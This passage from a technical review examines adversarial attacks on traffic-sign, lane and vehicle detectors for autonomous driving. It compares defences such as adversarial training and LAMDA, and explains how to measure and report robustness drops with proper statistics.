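$$13p>21(1-p),$$

which means that more than 62% of signs must be altered. For ViT-small the figure is 43%. Almost every sign on a real road is unaltered, so both networks would make more mistakes in total after this training. Counting all mistakes equally is a simplification, since an attacker would choose the signs where a mistake does most harm.

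The vision-language models paid much less for the same treatment. The clean accuracy of NVILA-8B and Qwen-VL-7B changed by less than 3 points.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues do not name the attack they used in training, which makes the gains of 13 and 37 points hard to interpret. They cite Madry and colleagues, whose method normally uses PGD noise. If they trained with PGD noise, the shadows in the test were a new kind of attack, and the gains would be strong evidence that protection can carry over to unseen attacks. That would be in tension with the paper's own claim that adversarial training often fails against such attacks.

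If the team trained on shadows instead, only the individual test images were new. The gains would not show how the networks handle other attacks, and an error rate of 31% to 40% on an attack used in training would be a poor result for such a large loss of accuracy on clean images. The team describes its adversarial images as unseen during training, but this refers to the networks fine-tuned on ordinary driving data and doesn't establish what the adversarially trained versions were trained on.

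### Earlier tests across attacks

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) trained networks against pixel noise and tested them on three physical attacks: stickers on stop signs, patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition, and a printed patch. Adversarial training with PGD gave very limited protection, as did randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers.

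They then changed the set $S$. Their training attack places a small rectangle on the image, searches for a harmful position, and fills the rectangle with an optimised pattern. Networks trained this way resisted the physical attacks well, even though those attacks used spectacles and stickers instead of rectangles. Protection therefore carried over to attacks that share an important feature with the training attack, in this case a strong change confined to a small area.

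*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised in 2023, turned the idea into a general benchmark for photographs of everyday objects. It adds eighteen attacks that are not limited to faint pixel noise, including simulated snow and elastic distortion. The software optimises each attack against the network under test. Developers may train on anything except the test attacks. The main score is the network's average accuracy over eight core attacks. The team found that a network's robustness to pixel noise was a poor guide to this score.

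The original version, from 2019, used a different score that accounts for how hard each attack is to resist. For a network $M$ and an attack $A$ at six strengths $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$,

$$UAR(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_k Acc(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_k ATA(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

$Acc$ is the network's accuracy under the attack, and $ATA$ is the accuracy of a network adversarially trained against that attack. If a network trained on noise averages 30% accuracy under shadows and one trained on shadows averages 60%, the score is 50. A score like this would help interpret the sign results above, because it separates how hard the shadows are from how well training on another attack carries over to them.

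### Noise training and misleading roads

LanEvil++ includes a more recent test of the same question for lane detection. Zhang and colleagues applied PGD adversarial training to two lane networks, LaneATT and UFLD, and tested them on the benchmark's images of shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic. They also tried four ways of varying the training images: masking out a square, pasting in objects, shifting the colours, and blending pairs of images. Each of the five methods raised accuracy by less than 1.5 points, and the average gain was 1.24.

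The undefended networks had lost 5.3 and 4.4 points on the illusions, so noise training recovered at most about a third of the loss. This agrees with the earlier result on stickers. However, the illusions are accidental, so the test does not show how a noise-trained lane network would perform against an optimised road patch.

The team's own defence, AAM++, gained an average of 4.23 points. It starts with images on which the network's accuracy is below the dataset average. A heat map shows which parts of each image most influence the network. The software cuts out rectangles around areas of high or low attention that overlap little with the true lane lines, and pastes them into other training images. High-attention pieces go where attention is normally low, and vice versa. The network then has to learn to find the lanes despite the distraction.

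How far this counts as protection against unseen alterations depends on where the hard examples come from. If they are pieces cut from images with illusions, rather than from the benchmark's clean training images, the network has already trained on the kind of alteration used in the test. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which they used for the lane networks. They report that LaneATT scored 1 to 2 points higher with AAM++ than with other defences under several ordinary disturbances, such as snow and blur, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to illusions.

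The size of the gain is also hard to check. When the team varied the defence's settings, LaneATT scored 89% to 90% in accuracy and 83% to 84% in F1. Without the defence, the version used in the main test scored only 78.85% in accuracy and 53.80% in F1, even on unaltered images. Either the team tested the settings on different images or with a larger network, or the defence improved LaneATT by far more than 4.23 points.

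### Nine defences that need no adversarial images

The LAMDA paper trains all of its networks on clean images only, so light, shadow and RP2 stickers are all unseen attacks. This excludes adversarial training from the comparison. The paper tests nine defences that change ordinary training or process the image before classification, and reports the best setting found for each.

The table summarises the effect of each defence across four networks and two datasets. Each network and dataset pair faces three attacks, giving 24 attacked cases per defence. The averages are in percentage points of accuracy, calculated from the published changes.

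| Defence | Attacked cases improved, of 24 | Average change under attack | Worst change under attack | Average change on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram equalisation (evens out contrast) | 12 | +0.9 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Bit-depth reduction (fewer brightness levels) | 11 | +0.3 | −6.0 | +0.1 |
| Blur and noise in training | 9 | −5.2 | −23.3 | −2.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 8 | −5.4 | −60.8 | −9.7 |
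| JPEG compression | 7 | −1.9 | −11.8 | −0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 4 | −7.0 | −37.8 | −1.5 |
| Dropout | 4 | −6.0 | −28.8 | −1.8 |
| Median filter (smooths neighbouring pixels) | 3 | −5.2 | −12.8 | −2.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1 | −7.2 | −29.4 | −6.8 |

Every defence made at least one case worse. Across all 216 attacked cases, the defences improved accuracy in 59 and reduced it in nearly three quarters.

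Several of these methods are meant to remove fine pixel noise, which probably explains much of their failure. A median filter or JPEG compression can remove a faint pattern, but a shadow is large and smooth, so it survives both while the sign's small symbol loses detail. Like noise training, these defences can lower accuracy on alterations they were not built for. JPEG compression raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on GTSRB by 8.7 points under the RP2 attack but lowered it by 11.8 points under the shadow attack.

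A defense that helped against an attack on one dataset did not always help against the same attack on another. Reducing the bit depth improved ViT-B/16's performance against RP2 by 9.0 points on German signs but lowered it by 6.0 points on American ones.

Randomized smoothing with ResNet-18 on LISA gave the worst result. Clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 27.6%, and accuracy under shadow fell from 61.6% to 0.8%. Accuracy under RP2 rose slightly, to 51.7%, so according to the table this network classified signs with stickers far more accurately than clean ones. The paper attributes the collapse to instability on that dataset but doesn't discuss the RP2 figure.

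Histogram equalisation did the least damage, partly because it barely changed the results on GTSRB. Eight of the twelve changes there for ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and Swin-T are exactly 0.001 points up or down. For one image to change accuracy by 0.001 points, the test set would need 100,000 images, and GTSRB has just over 50,000 in total. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such small changes, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

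### Matching figures in two papers

The latest version of the three-task study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues also has a table of defences, covering YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small. The table lists 24 changes in accuracy, 12 of which match, to two decimals, changes that the LAMDA paper reports for different networks in its GTSRB table.

| Network in the 2025 study | Network in the 2026 paper | Matching changes | Clean accuracy before any defence (%) | Shadow accuracy before any defence (%) |
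|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | Swin-T | 8 | 96.20 and 99.48 | 23.12 and 71.07 |
| YOLOv5-cls | ResNet-18 | 4 | 94.88 and 96.01 | 55.82 and 61.38 |

The starting accuracies differ in both pairs, so the matching changes lead to different final scores. Until someone explains the overlap, the two tables shouldn't count as independent evidence about these defences, and it is unclear which networks the matching changes describe.

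### LAMDA

LAMDA uses written descriptions of signs to guide an ordinary classifier during training. The team shows training images to NVILA, one of the vision-language models from the three-task study, and asks for a one-sentence description of each sign's shape, colours and symbols. OpenCLIP, a network that places texts and images in a shared numerical space, converts the descriptions into vectors. The team averages the vectors for each class into one reference vector, then makes a second set of vectors from the class names, such as "speed limit 50".

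The classifier then trains on three losses at once:

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda L_{align}+\mu L_{proto}.$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. For $L_{align}$, a small add-on network converts the classifier's image features into a vector in the text space. The loss falls as this vector moves closer to the description of the correct class and away from the others. $L_{proto}$ compares the classifier's scores with the similarities between class names, so reading a 50 km/h sign as 60 counts as a smaller error than reading it as "no entry". After training, the team discards the add-on and all the text vectors, so the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

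These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |
| | ResNet-34 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +9.3 | +5.1 |
| | Swin-T | +0.5 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| | ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +4.3 | +8.2 | +1.9 |
| LISA | ResNet-18 | −0.2 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| | ResNet-34 | +0.9 | +13.2 | +6.5 | +7.9 |
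| | Swin-T | +0.9 | +11.3 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| | ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +10.2 | +2.8 |

LAMDA improved results in all 24 attacked cases, by 5.4 points on average, and had the largest gain of any method in 19 of them. Even with LAMDA, the networks still make too many errors to be safe. ResNet-18 correctly classifies 73.9% of shadowed German signs, and ResNet-34 correctly classifies 55.5% of American signs under the light attack.

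The clean scores on GTSRB are unusually uniform. The four networks started between 96.0% and 99.5%, and the published changes bring all four to 99.99%, or about one error in 10,000 signs.

The two added losses work much better together than apart. For ResNet-18 on shadowed GTSRB signs, alignment alone gained 3.0 points, the class names alone gained 4.9, and the two together gained 12.5. Putting more weight on the text by doubling both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ from 1 to 2 left the same network 1.9 points below its original clean accuracy and 1.6 below its original accuracy under light. The team seems to have compared these settings on the same adversarial images it used for the final results, which would make the chosen setting look somewhat better than it is.

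The meaning of the text appears to matter. When ResNet-18 was retrained with irrelevant content in place of the descriptions and names, its accuracy under shadow fell by 6.4 points, whereas with the original text it rose by 12.5. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't come merely from the extra losses, though it covers only one network and one dataset.

LAMDA's gains are smaller than the 13 and 37 points from adversarial training in the three-task study, but LAMDA did not cause the loss of 21 to 28 points on clean images that adversarial training did. No study has tested both methods on the same networks and images, so we don't know which is the better choice for a given attack.

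MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested LAMDA on the real Speed Limit 35 sign with the printed bars. Correct classifications rose from 6 to 12 out of 16 (37.5% to 75%). If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 18% to 61% before and 51% to 90% after. The true uncertainty is greater because the networks all saw the same four photographs.

Some of LAMDA's gains on the digital images may come from making a classifier less like the source models, gtsrb-cnn and lisa-cnn. The LAMDA paper tests only transferred attacks and leaves adaptive attackers with direct access to the protected network to future work.

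## How to measure and compare the drops

The drops reported so far range from under 1 point, for a sign classifier attacked with the simplest pixel noise, to 92 points, for one attacked with a patch around the sign's edge. They vary partly because the networks and attacks differ, and partly because researchers chose different adversarial images, scores and test sets. In the three-task study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, for example, the vehicle detector lost the fewest points of accuracy, but by another reasonable measure it lost more than the lane network and one of the two sign classifiers.

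### The experiments side by side

In this table, "remade" means that the attacker optimised the images afresh for each network. Ranges cover the networks in each test.

| Task and attack | Source model | Remade? | Metric | Clean (%) | Drop (points) | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadow (three-task study) | Not named | Not stated | Accuracy | 94.9 and 96.2 | 39.1 and 73.1 | Not stated |
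| Lanes, road patch (same study) | Not named | Not stated | Accuracy, three answers | 90.9 | 40.4 | 2,000 images |
| Vehicles, camouflage (same study) | Not named | Not stated | Accuracy | 97.0 | 34.7 | 3,000 images |
| Signs, shadow on GTSRB (LAMDA paper) | gtsrb-cnn | No | Accuracy | 96.0 to 99.5 | 28.4 to 39.4 | Not stated |
| Signs, PGD noise of 0.03 on GTSRB (Gao and colleagues) | Not named | Not stated | Accuracy | 94.3 to 98.2 | 40.6 to 47.4 | 6,315 images |
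| Signs, edge patch (Ji and colleagues) | Each tested network | Yes | Accuracy | 100, by selection | 80.1 to 92.0 | 265 images |
| Signs, hiding attacks on production cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) | YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN | No | Drives with the sign displayed | 100 | 6.7 | 90 drives |
| Lanes, accidental illusions (Zhang and colleagues) | None | No | Accuracy, lane points | 69.4 to 90.0 | 4.1 to 7.5 | 36,041 altered images |
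| Lanes, road patch (Sato and Chen) | Each tested network | Yes | Accuracy, lane points | 72 to 94 | 19 to 51 | 30 clips, two directions |
| Vehicles, RAUCA camouflage | YOLOv3 | No | AP | 70.0 to 89.9 | 28.8 to 49.5 | 7,593 images |
| Vehicles, ACTIVE camouflage, six detectors (Lian and colleagues) | Chosen by ACTIVE's designers | No | AP | 63.6 to 92.9 | 14.2 to 66.9 | 7,200 images |

Two drops are comparable when they were measured on matching scenes with the same metric, and the attacker was equally well prepared for both networks. Few pairs of drops from different rows meet these conditions.

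| Pair | Drops (points) | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| UFLD and LaneATT under Sato and Chen's patches | 51 and 43 | Yes. Same clips, and a new patch for each network |
| GANet and SCNN under accidental illusions | 7.5 and 4.1 | Yes. Same images, and no network was the source model |
| ResNet-34 and Swin-T under the LAMDA paper's shadows | 39 and 28 | Only for an attacker who prepares shadows on gtsrb-cnn |
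| LaneATT under patches and under illusions | 43 and 5 | Roughly. Same kind of score, but different roads and training images |
| YOLOv5-cls and ResNet-34 under shadows | 39.1 and 39.4 | No. Source model and darkness may differ |
| CLRerNet and LaneATT under road patches | 40 and 43 | No. One score counts steering answers, the other lane points |
| YOLOv5-dt and YOLOv3 under RAUCA-type camouflage | 35 and 40 | No. One score is accuracy, the other AP |

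Controlling for the effect of a random pattern can change how two attacks compare. Both camouflage tests used Faster R-CNN, which had a clean AP of 76.1% in the RAUCA test and 77.2% in the ACTIVE test, a benchmark by Lian and colleagues. ACTIVE lowered the detector's AP by 63.1 points, almost twice the 35.5 points for RAUCA. However, a random pattern alone lowered it by 39.7 points in the ACTIVE test and 10.9 in the RAUCA test. Beyond the random pattern, ACTIVE removed 23.4 points and RAUCA 24.6. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from the scenes or the random patterns, which also differed between the tests. Of the AP that remained with the random pattern, ACTIVE removed 62% and RAUCA 38%, so ACTIVE still looks stronger by that measure.

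### Why a fixed set favours networks unlike its source

Faint pixel noise gives the simplest case. Let $g_{A,i}$ be the rate at which network A's error grows as pixel $i$ gets brighter. An attacker who may change each pixel by $\epsilon$ brightens the pixels where $g_{A,i}$ is positive and darkens the others, which raises A's error by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_{A,i}|$. The same noise changes network B's error by about

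$$\epsilon\sum_i s_i\,|g_{B,i}|,$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the two networks respond to pixel $i$ in the same direction and $-1$ if they respond in opposite directions. Let $q$ be the share of B's total sensitivity, $\sum_i|g_{B,i}|$, that lies in pixels where they agree. The noise then does $2q-1$ times as much damage to B as noise made for B would have done. With $q=0.7$ that is 40%, and with $q=0.5$ it is nothing.

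B can therefore score well on images made for A even if B is extremely sensitive to noise, as long as it is sensitive to a different pattern than A. The formula holds only for small changes, but the reasoning also applies to shadows and patches, which an attacker places where the source model is weak.

The edge patch of Ji and colleagues shows how far this can distort a ranking. When they attacked each network directly, MobileNetV3 was the easiest to fool, with an attack success rate of 92.0%, followed by ResNet18, GTSRB-CNN and ResNet50. On printed images made for GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3 was the hardest to fool, at 43.3%. Someone who saw only the printed results would pick the network that did worst under direct attack. The direct test was digital, but printing lowered the attack's success rate on GTSRB-CNN by only about 6 points, so printing probably explains little of MobileNetV3's fall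 from 92% to 43%.

### What an adaptive attack adds

Worst-case robustness is the probability that a network gets an image right whatever the attacker does within an allowed set of alterations $S$:

$$R(f)=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in S\big].$$

Any real attack tries only some of the alterations in $S$, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for a given set of images. A fixed set of altered images tests one alteration per image, usually chosen for another network. An adaptive attack searches for alterations that harm the network under test, so its result is closer to the worst case, although a better search might lower accuracy further. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a survey of attacks on machine learning in cars, recommends adaptive attacks for this upper bound, along with transferred images, random noise and black-box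 attacks.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced attacks that defeated defensive distillation, then a well-known defence, and recommended two tests for new defences. The first is to attack the protected network directly with a powerful method. The second is to make images that fool an unprotected network by a wide margin and show that they don't fool the protected one. This transfer test supplements the direct attack but doesn't replace it.

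*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, gives a checklist for avoiding common mistakes. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which tests its own defence, goes through the main items. Researchers should describe precisely what the attacker knows and can do, report clean accuracy, and include attacks that the network didn't meet in training. They should also plot the attack's success against the size of the alteration, check that the attacker's search has converged, and confirm that the adaptive attack does more damage than any other.

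That last check tests the attack as much as the network. An adaptive attacker can always reuse a transferred image, so if transferred images do more damage than adaptive ones, the adaptive search has failed to find the strongest attack available.

The LAMDA paper meets some of these requirements. It reports clean accuracy and tests three attacks that were not used in training, but it does not test an adaptive attack or report results for alterations of different sizes. Carlini and colleagues call the requirements "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy all of them.

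Researchers who test several attacks can also calculate a worst-case score, which counts an image as correct only if the network resists every attack on it. The LAMDA paper reports accuracies of 75.6%, 71.1% and 66.9% for Swin-T on GTSRB under light, shadow and RP2, an average of 71.2%. The worst-case score can't exceed 66.9%, the lowest of the three. If all three attacks were tested on the same set of signs, it could be as low as 13.6%, because each attack might fool the network on different signs within that set. If the errors were independent, it would be about 36%. The paper doesn't report which signs the network misclassified under each attack, so an attacker who can choose among the three might succeed on anywhere from 33.1% to 86.4% of the signs.

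### The case for fixed sets

Using a fixed set of adversarial images takes far less computation than remaking the attacks for each detector. Lian and colleagues combined 23 attacks with 48 detectors. Remaking every attack for every detector would take up to 1,104 optimisations, and a single camouflage pattern can require tens of thousands of rendered images.

Tests on stored images are also easier to repeat, because two laboratories can use the same images instead of rebuilding the attack. Many teams don't publish their attack code, and a rebuilt attack may be weaker or stronger than the original. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* rebuilt three hiding attacks and tested them with the original source models and distances. RP2 and FTE came within 3 points of their published success rates, but SIB succeeded in 84.5% of cases, compared with the published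 60.5%.

Fixed sets of adversarial images can also be realistic. The production-car study describes transfer from public models as the most realistic threat to commercial systems, because manufacturers keep their networks secret and nobody has a general way to reconstruct them. Testing an adaptive attack with full access to the weights would be less relevant to someone worried about vandals.

Still, keeping the network secret gives limited protection. An attacker who knows nothing about it could rent the same model of car, try several altered signs and keep one that works. Developers can also train on a public set of adversarial images, and a good score on that set is then weak evidence of how the network will perform on new ones.

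A fixed set of adversarial images estimates how well existing attacks transfer to a network, while an adaptive attack estimates how well the network would resist a determined attacker. A team that can run only a fixed set can reduce the bias by using several source models of different designs, reporting the results for each separately, and leaving the source models out of the ranking.

### Points, percentages and chance

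A drop in percentage points ignores how much accuracy the network had to lose. One remedy is to divide the drop by the clean score. Another also takes account of guessing:

$$\text{share of above-chance accuracy lost}=\frac{a_{clean}-a_{attack}}{a_{clean}-a_{chance}}.$$

With balanced classes, chance accuracy is 1/43 for German traffic signs, 1/3 for steering directions and 1/2 for whether a car is present. The table shows all three measures, calculated from the accuracies MohajerAnsari and colleagues reported.

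| Network | Drop (points) | Share of clean accuracy lost (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls, signs | 39.1 | 41 | 42 |
| ViT-small, signs | 73.1 | 76 | 78 |
| CLRerNet, lanes | 40.4 | 44 | 70 |
| YOLOv5-dt, vehicles | 34.7 | 36 | 74 |

If YOLOv5-cls represents the sign task, vehicle detection goes from the least affected task to the most affected when the measure accounts for guessing. This is because random guessing would get half of the vehicle answers right but almost none of the sign answers. ViT-small ranks first on every measure, so these numbers don't support a general ranking of the three tasks.

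The chance-adjusted column depends heavily on the assumption of balanced classes. If 39% of the vehicle images show a car, as the published scores suggest, a program that always answers "no car" scores 61%. The detector's 62.27% under attack is barely better, and its above-chance loss becomes 96%. Requiring a well-placed box around each car would not change this, because the answer "no car" needs no box. For lanes, if half of the test images were labelled "straight", always answering "straight" would score 50%, and CLRerNet's 50.51% would be barely better.

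Accuracy can fall below chance. An attacker who forces one particular wrong answer can push it to zero, and the share of above-chance accuracy lost then exceeds 100%.

Counting mistakes requires no assumption about class balance. Under attack, YOLOv5-cls made 8.6 times as many mistakes as on clean images, CLRerNet 5.4 times and YOLOv5-dt 12.6 times. But this ratio exaggerates small differences between very accurate networks. For the same accuracy under attack, it is twice as high if the clean error rate was 1% instead of 2%.

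Switching from points to percentages can also reverse a ranking within one task. On the misleading roads that Zhang and colleagues tested, UFLD's F1 fell by 8.1 points, the smallest drop among seven lane networks, and GANet's fell by 14.6, the largest. But UFLD started at only 31.65%, so it lost 26% of its clean F1, more than any other network, while GANet lost 18%. GANet still finds more lanes on those roads, with an attacked F1 of 68.64% against UFLD's 23.57%, but neither measure of the drop shows this. Researchers should therefore publish the clean and attacked scores, so that readers can calculate either drop.

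### Precision on emptier roads

Even a correct precision score applies only to roads with the same share of cars as the test set. Let $r$ be the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate on images without a car, and $\pi$ the share of images with one. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that an attack lowers a detector's recall from 0.97 to 0.6 and raises its false-alarm rate from 0.03 to 0.2.

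| Share of images with a car | Clean precision (%) | Precision under attack (%) | Drop in precision (points) | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 97 | 75 | 22 | 27 |
| One tenth | 78 | 25 | 53 | 19 |
| One hundredth | 25 | 3 | 22 | 17 |

All three rows use the same detector and the same attack. Three out of four of the detector's reports are correct when half of the images contain cars, but only one in four is correct when a tenth do. Precision drops most in the middle row because, when cars are very rare, the detector already raises many false alarms on clean images. Accuracy under attack rises as cars become rarer, because the detector then handles empty roads better than roads with cars.

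The same calculation applies to YOLOv5-dt. Its published scores suggest a false-alarm rate of about 39% under attack, so if a tenth of the road images contained a car, its precision would be about 15%.

Readers can calculate precision for the share of cars on their own roads when a study reports recall and the false-alarm rate, provided that cars and empty roads are as hard to classify there as in the test set. If two studies report only precision and F1, their results are comparable only when their test sets contain similar shares of cars.

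### Margins of error

A score from a test set is an estimate. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the usual 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near 50%, this gives 2.2 points either way for 2,000 images. Cutting the margin in half takes four times as many images.

The formula is unreliable in small tests. If an attack succeeds in three drives out of three, the formula gives a success rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Wilson's interval works better because it covers the true rates that are compatible with the observed count.

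The intervals given earlier for LAMDA's test on a real sign are Wilson intervals. The undefended networks got 6 of 16 cases right, which gives a Wilson interval of 18% to 61%, while the usual formula would give 14% to 61%. The protected networks got 12 right, and their Wilson interval overlaps the one for the undefended networks. That overlap doesn't show whether LAMDA helped, because both sets of networks were tested on the same photographs.

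These intervals also account only for the choice of images, not for how much the score would change if the team retrained the network or reran the attacker's search from another starting point.

### Testing paired images

Most adversarial images have a clean original, so researchers can compare the two versions of each image. Suppose a network classifies 2,000 signs, first clean and then with a faint shadow.

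| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 1,750 | 50 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 10 | 190 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If the two scores came from different signs, the margin of error for the drop would be 1.9 points, barely enough to rule out no effect. With pairs, only the images whose result changed add uncertainty. Write $b$ for the 50 that became wrong and $c$ for the 10 that became right. The drop and its margin are

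$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which gives 2.0 points plus or minus 0.8.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the shadow had no systematic effect, each changed image would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 50 to 10 would be less than one in a million.

The accuracies alone aren't enough for this test. If the network had gone from right to wrong on 240 images and from wrong to right on 200, accuracy would still have fallen from 90% to 88%, but the margin would have been 2.1 points, which is larger than the drop. A paper therefore has to publish $b$ and $c$ or the result for each image.

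For LAMDA's real sign, the training method corrected six more cases than it broke, but the totals of 6 and 12 don't show how many it corrected and how many it broke. If it corrected six and broke none, McNemar's exact test gives a probability of 0.03 for a result at least this uneven by chance. If it corrected ten and broke four, which would give the same totals, the probability is 0.18.

Both calculations treat the 16 cases as independent. If each of the four photographs counts as one case instead, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 even when all four improve, so four photographs are too few to reach the conventional 0.05 level.

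### Frames from the same drive

Consecutive video frames resemble one another, and a network that misreads one will often misread the next. If each drive contributes $m$ frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in two frames from the same drive, $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

The 50,292 test images of Zhang and colleagues come from 94 driving scenarios, in runs of 50 to 300 consecutive frames. Zhang and colleagues don't report how strongly errors within a run are correlated. With 200 frames per run, the set would carry as much information as about 2,400 independent images if the correlation were 0.1, or about 500 if it were 0.5. The margin of error for a rate near 50% would then be 2.0 or 4.4 percentage points, instead of the 0.4 calculated by treating every image as independent.

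The safest approach is to calculate the drop separately for each drive and treat the drives as the sample. Zhang and colleagues published enough detail to do this for their small robot car. It completed 8, 7, 8 and 9 of ten runs on four plain routes, and 2, 2, 4 and 1 after the team added shadows or road damage. The completion rate fell by 60, 50, 40 and 80 percentage points, an average of 57.5.

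The margin of error is about 18 points if all the runs are treated as independent. It rises to about 27 points if the four routes are treated as the sample, which puts the drop between 30 and 85 points. Both calculations show a clear drop, but its size on a new route is much less certain than one would expect from 80 runs.

For larger tests, researchers can resample whole drives. They draw drives at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original test, then recalculate the drop. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Each clean drive must stay with its altered versions, or the resampling loses the advantage of pairing.

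### A minimum report

The following details would let readers check and compare most of the drops in the first table.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Source model | The network behind each set of adversarial images, and whether the attacker remade them for each tested network |
| Budget | The size of the alteration, the number of queries or optimisation steps, and scores at several sizes |
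| Controls | The same scenes without an alteration, and with a random one of the same size and position |
| Counts | The confusion matrix before and after the attack, and the number of images that changed in each direction |
| Averaging rule | Macro, weighted or single-class scores, and the formula for F1 |
| Thresholds | The confidence and IoU thresholds, with the same values in the clean and attacked tests |
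| Intervals | A margin of error for every drop, calculated over drives or physical signs where frames are related |
| Attacks | A score for each attack and a worst-case score for each image across all of them, with at least one adaptive attack |
| Driving outcome | One result for the whole system, such as distance from the lane centre, a missed stop or a collision, with and without the attack |

Much of this needs no extra work, because the team already has the information when it calculates accuracy. The random controls, the extra budgets and the adaptive attack need more computing time. The driving test needs the most work, but it matters because the earlier experiments show that steering can tolerate misplaced lane points, and that a car that stores detected signs can display one its camera missed in most frames.
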